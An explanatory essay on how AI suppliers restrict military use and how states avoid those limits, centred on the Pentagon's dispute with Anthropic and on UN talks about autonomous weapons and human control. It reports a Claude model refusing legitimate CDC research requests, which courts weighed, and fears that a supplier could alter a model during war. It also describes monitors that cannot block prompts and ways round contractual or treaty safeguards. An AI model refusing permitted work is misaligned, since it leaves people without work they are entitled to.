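Armed forces get much of their AI from private companies, some of which restrict how customers may use it. The best-known dispute over these restrictions is between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose language model Claude helped American staff analyse intelligence and plan operations. Israel has had similar problems with Microsoft.

### How suppliers set limits and states avoid them

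The simplest limit is a contract or usage policy in which the customer promises not to use the software for certain purposes. A supplier can also enforce limits by training the model to refuse some requests, running filters that block them, or keeping the model on its own servers so that nobody can load it into a drone. As a last resort, it can end the service.

A state can insist on a contract that allows any lawful use, or one that forbids the company from ending the service. It can run the software on its own servers, or download an open-weight model, a trained model that its developer has published for others to run. It may also be able to compel a company by law. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry to serve national defence.

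A supplier's ability to enforce its conditions depends largely on where the model runs. If an army uses the model through the supplier's cloud, the supplier can cut off access within hours. An army with a copy on its own network can keep using that copy, but needs the supplier for the next version.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out its terms in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, under looser rules than ordinary customers. Staff could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

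Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Hegseth's "AI-first" memo required that clause in all the department's AI contracts. By late February Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were supplying a new internal military network, but Anthropic was not, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

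In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to power them (Amodei, 2026). He did not reject such weapons on principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but it had not accepted. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values.

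The Pentagon's main argument concerned who controls military operations, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that the company's terms would constrain the department beyond what the law requires, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Michael was also alarmed that the department relied on one company. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, and Michael told Hegseth the department had no alternative, according to Fortune (2026).

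Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Such a call could take minutes that a commander doesn't have. The requirement would also have given Anthropic a say in individual operations, a role that Amodei said no private company should have. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

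Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance, but they disagreed about what the law already prevents. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Amodei pointed out that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. American policy on autonomous weapons also does not require a person to approve every attack. If Parnell described the Pentagon's intentions accurately, Anthropic's limits would have restricted it little. But under an "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could later change those intentions without asking Anthropic.

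### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep saboteurs and spies out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

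He refused, and on the afternoon of the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". His formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei wrote that it affected only customers who used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition.

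The negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation. The next morning, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Seven more months of Claude

American forces attacked Iran the day after the ban, while Claude was still built into Maven, their main intelligence and targeting platform. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Palantir, which makes Maven, had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of its software. But a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models".

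The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Anthropic's products. It said on 5 October that it had done so, over five weeks after Hegseth's deadline. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had used Claude in operations against Iran as recently as the week before. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, said the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play".

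The ban therefore had little effect on the most intense months of the Iran campaign, and Anthropic's two limits probably had even less. The BBC's sources said staff fed data from Maven into Claude and other models to identify potential military targets. Neither limit prohibited this if a person then approved each strike. Amodei wrote in February that, to his knowledge, the limits had not held back the military's use of Claude. Nobody appears to have identified an operation that they stopped.

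### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it. She also found that Hegseth had misused a law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was arguing instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

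On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority relied on a 2018 law that it said does not require a bad motive. What counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had given that episode little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

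The appeals court's concern makes most sense for future versions of Claude. Anthropic cannot change a model that is already on the Pentagon's network, but it could train the next one to refuse certain military tasks. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. A test could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, but that risk exists with any supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the broader case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

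Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, but as of 5 December there appears to be no public report of a decision.

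Anthropic's relations with the White House have improved, and Trump called Amodei "great" in the autumn, but the Pentagon has not changed its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Neither restriction was among the two that Anthropic defended in February, so he may have meant its earlier or standard terms. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he said "not for sort of war activities", a less complete denial than the department's statement in October.

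### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within days of the ban and published part of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs its own safety filters. In July 2026 it said its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

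The BBC reports that Google has also signed a contract, but the company does not appear to have published comparable detail. Hegseth's memo suggests that Google also had to accept any lawful use of its AI.

| Supplier | Uses allowed | Stated exceptions | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until 2026 | Most intelligence and military work | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only |
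| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Mass domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons; high-stakes automated decisions | Contract, cloud-only service, its own filters |
| Google | Probably any lawful use | No published wording | Unknown |

Critics doubt that OpenAI's wording forbids much. In *Perfectly Transparent*, the blogger drew337494 notes that the clause on autonomous weapons refers to the Pentagon's own directive, which requires rigorous testing of such weapons but does not ban them. In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

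OpenAI's technical safeguards may matter more than the wording of its conditions. Because its model runs in the cloud, a drone that has lost its radio link could not use it to choose a target in the last seconds of flight. A headquarters with a good connection could still use the model to assign targets to a swarm, and OpenAI would have to rely on its filters to detect this.

The arrangement fits poorly with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael warned that a supplier might interfere with a model during a war. A company that runs and updates filters on a cloud service could do that more easily than one whose model stays unchanged on a military network. The Pentagon may have secured unpublished promises from OpenAI, or it may trust OpenAI more.

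### Israel's dependence on foreign companies

In September 2025 Microsoft blocked Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, from some of its cloud and AI services. The month before, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to Ynetnews, Microsoft found that the unit had used the company's Azure cloud for a mass surveillance system in Gaza and the West Bank.

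Microsoft's cut-off was a stronger step than any Anthropic could take against the Pentagon, because the data were on Microsoft's own computers. But the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out soon after the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli military official told Ynet during the 2026 war that the IDF was still advancing its AI with help from "other major international companies". The cut-off made the unit change suppliers, but there is no public evidence that it ended the surveillance.

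Israel had prepared for such a decision in Nimbus, its $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. Ynetnews reports that the contract prevents either company from ending its services because of political pressure or a change of policy. The servers are in Israel, and local teams manage them. Employees at both companies have protested against Nimbus for years, but these clauses would make it hard for the companies to give in. The clauses have not been publicly tested, and they might give Israel little protection if the US government ordered the companies to stop.

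The IDF has more independence with an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, which it can run on its own servers without an internet connection and train on classified data. Meta's usage policy prohibits military uses of Llama, with exceptions for the United States and some allies, but Meta cannot see how an offline copy is used or switch it off. The developer has even less influence than Anthropic had, because the user can keep working without its cooperation.

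Israel's defence ministry is also funding AI that does not depend on American companies. It supports start-ups, and the arms makers Elbit, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries have large AI divisions that build software directly into missiles, drones and tanks. A domestic program may be enough for the IDF in a narrow task such as recognising a launcher, but replacing the largest general-purpose models would be much harder.

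Israeli software needs foreign chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, which does much of its development in Israel. If the United States banned chip exports to Israel, the IDF could keep using the processors it already has, but it would struggle to replace them as they wore out or to train much larger models.

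## Law, national policy and treaty talks on human judgement

A supplier's contract can restrict the use of AI more tightly than the law does, but it cannot make an unlawful strike lawful. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, regardless of the software used to prepare it. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or targeting software. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the states extended the talks by two years without deciding whether the result will be binding.

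### What a commander must know

The law sets no percentage of certainty that an attacker must reach before striking. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that spells out the three duties in most detail, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Judges look at what the attacker could have known at the time. In the 2003 Galić judgment, about the siege of Sarajevo, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

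By that test an officer may rely on software, as officers have long relied on radar and on other people's reports, but has to know how far to trust it. If a program mislabels two in every 100 trucks on desert roads and nobody has tested it in a farming district, the 2 per cent error rate is almost no guide to how often it will mislabel trucks there. The officer should also know how old the underlying data are and what the sensors could not detect.

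Relying on a label becomes unreasonable when an officer skips a feasible check. If a second drone can reach the truck in four minutes and the truck will stay for twenty, the officer has no good excuse for attacking based on the label alone. But four minutes may be too long if the truck is raising a missile to fire at a town, and the raised missile is itself strong evidence of what the truck is.

Proportionality depends on facts that targeting software seldom has, such as whether a launcher still has missiles. An empty launcher is a less valuable military target than one about to fire. Attackers must also cancel a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A commander cannot do this after launching a weapon that nobody can recall, and so needs to know more beforehand about what might change.

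Commanders are also responsible for the conditions in which their staff make decisions. A commander who allows reviewers 20 seconds per target largely determines what they can find out. People in experiments often accept a machine's wrong answers, so a hurried human check is weak evidence that a force did everything feasible.

### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though American policy requires legal reviews. Lawyers can usually review a rifle once, but they may need to review a drone again after a software update. If a drone recognised only tanks in January and an update in June lets it recognise pickup trucks, the January review would not cover how often it confuses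 an army pickup with a farmer's.

States have not agreed on when an update calls for a new review. The American delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that they needed more time on this point, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The Pentagon is shortening some of its reviews. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The ten days begin only when the lawyers have the information they need, so the limit does not shorten testing. However, officials may give interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. These rules are better suited to a jammer at a desert base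 than to an automatic gun beside an airport.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose a missile hits a timber lorry that software had labelled as a launcher, and kills the driver. The attacking state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If the strike broke the law, the state owes reparation even if no individual committed a crime. But a reasonable mistake does not break the law. If officers made every feasible check and the lorry looked like a launcher, the driver's family may have no legal claim.

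Convicting an individual is harder. Prosecutors normally have to prove that the accused meant to attack civilians or, in some courts, acted recklessly. An officer who believed the "launcher" label did not mean to attack civilians. Prosecutors might have a better case against a senior commander who knew from earlier strikes that the program confused lorries with launchers and kept using it without extra checks. Superiors can also be liable for crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent, but only if a subordinate committed a crime.

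Victims have had little success suing manufacturers. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives sued the US government and companies that helped make the ship's air defence system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability.

Mistaken strikes made without AI don't usually end in a trial either. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but charged none of them with a crime, because it judged the errors unintentional.

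AI may make responsibility harder to trace by involving more people in a single mistake. A clerk fails to update a record, a program repeats the outdated information, an analyst trusts the program and an officer trusts the analyst, which is roughly what officials described after Minab. But software can also log who saw a warning and ignored it, and investigators can use those logs if the military hands them over.

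States in Geneva agree that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed that wording in March in *Box V* (2026), and the experts kept the principle in their final report. A general therefore cannot blame the program, but the principle does not settle whether the clerk, analyst, officer or general should answer for a strike.

### Directive 3000.09

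The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), by Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, describes it as the first major update since 2012.

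The directive sets out which types of weapon need extra scrutiny but, as Lawfare explains, prohibits none. People have misread it in opposite ways. A former official whose office rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to imagine a stockpile of killer robots in the Pentagon's basement, while many people inside the building believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons.

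The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can override them.

US policy requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and its surroundings, and can differ between functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without having to control it manually.

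Most new US autonomous weapons need two senior reviews, one before formal development and another before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first and its purchasing chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends and that, if it can't, it will stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

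Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as a drone that steers itself onto a truck the pilot has marked.
- Supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them from sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects such as missiles. Phalanx is one.
- Supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles in the same way.
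- Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. The deputy secretary can waive most of the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

A loitering munition that searches a valley for launchers would need the review, but it is unclear how often the Pentagon has conducted one. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it. Either no programme had met the conditions in seven years, or officials had waived the review for those that did. If few weapons ever reach the senior officials, the review criteria matter mainly as guidance for designers.

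### An overdue revision and a disputed definition

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, until 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI, a Russian-language news site summarising a Washington Post investigation. No public report of one appears to exist as of 5 December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

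Other American documents suggest where the revision might go. The targeting doctrine the Pentagon approved in April says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Congress may add its own rules, since a Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

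The dispute over definitions is about how much of an attack the word "weapon" should cover. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, including sensors, targeting software and munitions, as one weapon system. The proposal fits how such attacks work. If software picks three vehicles out of 300 and assigns a drone to each, a reviewer who examines only the drones will miss the most important choice, which is which vehicles to attack.

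But a definition that wide could cover almost any software used at a headquarters, including mapping and weather forecasting programs. A review by three of the Pentagon's busiest officials could not keep up with software that changes monthly, so commanders would have a strong reason to ask for waivers.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that people use the term "autonomous weapons" in conflicting ways but favours a more limited update. One possible compromise is to keep the definition of a weapon unchanged and require a separate, faster review for software that nominates or ranks targets. Engineers and lawyers could conduct this review without senior officials, and repeat it when an update changes what the software recognises.

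### What governments want

In a brief statement at the September meeting, Israel's delegate called the CCW the most appropriate forum, stressed that the experts' report left open what kind of instrument might follow, and said Israel was ready to continue the discussion. In earlier sessions Israel had argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, that autonomous weapons could help armies spare civilians, and that people exercise judgement when they design and test a weapon as well as when they use it. Israeli officers say that a person always makes the decision to fire, but their government does not want a treaty that could require this.

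Russia was more explicit. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that the advantages of autonomous weapons could greatly reduce their humanitarian harm. The delegate also said each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control, an approach under which no outside body could find a state's controls too weak.

China supports developing rules within the CCW, provided everyone agrees to them, but it defines an unacceptable weapon very narrowly. In a 2022 paper, China listed five features that such a weapon would have, including that no human intervenes at any point and that nobody can switch it off. A weapon with an off switch would therefore fall outside the definition. China could support a ban on those terms without giving up any weapon it is known to want.

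Britain also prefers the CCW, and told the meeting that future work must draw on legal, military and technical expertise. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording is similar to the American phrase and equally flexible.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians or wounded and surrendering soldiers. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus carrying troops may cease to be a lawful target before the weapon arrives.

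Many governments want a binding treaty along those lines. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, support for negotiations based on the chair's draft grew from more than 40 states at the start of a session in March 2026 to more than 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the CCW's 128 parties.

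Singapore made the best argument for patience when its delegate said in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed outside it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives some support to both sides. Supporters negotiated it outside the CCW, and it helped to end most of the trade in mines although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 five countries that border Russia decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

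### What the September report lost

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), had worked since 2024 from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of comments. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. In March 2026, in den Bosch told Reuters that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but several provisions were removed in the last days of the talks.

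| Subject | Chair's drafts, June and July 2026 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control and human judgement | Required, with specific measures for putting them into practice | Required, with fewer and more general measures |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No specific prohibition |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Required | Removed |
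| Legal review after modifications | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |
| Weapons that target people | No ban | No ban |
| Responsibility | Remains with people | Remains with people |

The comparison draws on the ICRC paper and delegates' statements from a week later. Norway said the report no longer required a person to authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced many of the changes to the report at the last minute.

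The Washington Post identified those delegations as American and Russian. According to the Post, as relayed by RTVI, they made their deletions during about 15 hours of closed talks on the final day, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners out of the room. Each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other countries, and amendments came too quickly for small delegations to follow. The US State Department, Russia's foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper.

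According to the same investigation, the two delegations removed a provision that a person should check AI-selected targets before a strike. An opinion article on the website Formosa Deportiva says only that they "weakened" it. Both may be accurate, because the delegations could have removed the specific check but kept the general requirement for control and human judgement. Delegates interpret that requirement differently. Italy said people could exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Turkey put on record that the words created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

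UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* describes the check as mandatory, which overstates the loss. The draft was not binding, and attackers already have a legal duty to verify their targets. The deleted sentence would have made that duty more concrete, so an officer who approved a strike in a few seconds could have found it harder to claim to have complied.

The report still contained the first description of these weapons that states had agreed on, which took them 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The American delegate praised that description and the paragraphs on human judgement. Brazil regretted the deletions but called the report a firm foundation for negotiations. The ICRC's delegate called it "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end".

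### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked it.

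Delegates spent much of the week on other disputes. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and that delegates reached a compromise only after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. The group of experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

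Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

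The new mandate is a modest advance because the experts now have to write the instrument, whereas before they had to list elements it might contain. But the states that removed safeguards in September can remove them again, and can refuse to make the result binding in 2028. Supporters of a treaty have to decide how much of its content they would give up to keep those states in the negotiations.

### Votes and summits elsewhere

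The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. In December 2025 it adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those against. According to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution in October 2026 in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. The full Assembly does not appear to have voted on it by 5 December.

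These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly could use its majority to start treaty talks of its own. The resulting treaty would probably be stronger, but the main military powers would probably not join. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that moving them out of the CCW could deepen divisions.

Governments have also discussed military AI more broadly, including decision support. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 non-binding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

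Officials made some of the same arguments in September 2026 at China's Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing that does not negotiate agreements. They warned that AI was leaving less time for human review and called for meaningful human control over lethal force, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI on the Battlefield*, which summarises a Reuters report.

### One drone strike under two standards

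Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but most versions require people to understand the weapon, to limit where, when and what it may attack, and to be able to step in.

Suppose an officer sends a loitering munition to search ten kilometres of a valley road for half an hour and attack any missile launcher it finds. Jamming cuts the radio link after ten minutes. Fifteen minutes later the munition dives onto a launcher that nobody at headquarters has seen.

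The attack could well meet the American standard. The officer chose the valley, the time limit and the kind of target, and could have judged beforehand that few civilians would be there. If the munition had passed its senior reviews and worked as tested, the officer would have exercised judgement at launch, and the directive does not require further judgement at impact.

A strict version of meaningful human control would forbid the attack, because nobody could stop the weapon during its last 15 minutes. The ICRC's proposals might allow it, because a launcher is military by nature and the officer had set a short time and a small area. If refugees were using the road, the ICRC's requirement to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects would be much harder to meet. The American standard might also rule out the attack in that case, but its term "appropriate" sets no specific limit on the number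 of refugees or the minutes without a link.

The practical difference is therefore smaller than one might expect from the slogans when the target is a vehicle in an empty valley, but it grows when civilians are nearby or the target is a person. Vague wording lets an army adjust to new situations, but it also makes it hard for a court or another government to show that the army exceeded the limits.

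### A suspect proposed by software

Suppose a program gives a man a score of 85 because his phone records resemble those of known militants. An officer spends 20 seconds confirming that the suspect is male and approves a strike, and that night a jet drops a guided bomb on the man's home.

Directive 3000.09 barely applies to this decision, because the program is not a weapon and the bomb, which flies to a point that a person chose, needs no senior review. Formally, a person has exercised judgement over the use of force, though the officer learned almost nothing about the man.

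The strike would violate the principle of meaningful human control, because a person who cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one has no real control over it. A treaty based on the Geneva definition would still not apply, because that definition covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Here a person approved the target and a pilot released the bomb. The deleted check on AI-selected targets was also part of a text about autonomous weapons, so restoring it might not have covered this strike.

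Only general humanitarian law clearly applies. The officer had to do everything feasible to verify that the man was a fighter, and briefly checking that he was male falls far short of that if better intelligence was available. The commander also had to weigh the expected deaths of the man's family and neighbours. An outsider would need the military's records to prove a violation of either duty.

The Pentagon has guidelines that do reach decision support, but they are weaker than the directive. They consist of six "responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 memo, including testing and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the GAO, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects at the department, including tools that identify targets or help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*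 (2026) gives the results:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements did not align with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

The six projects with identified risks are the least worrying, because a careful team should find risks. The three without monitoring matter more, because nobody would notice if a program trained in one war began to mislabel people in the next. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

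Armed forces could also use the gap between the two kinds of rule to get around a future treaty. For the munition over the valley, a manufacturer could add a screen that asks an officer to approve each attack within four seconds. The munition would then no longer select and attack targets on its own, so it could fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the officer approved every target it found.
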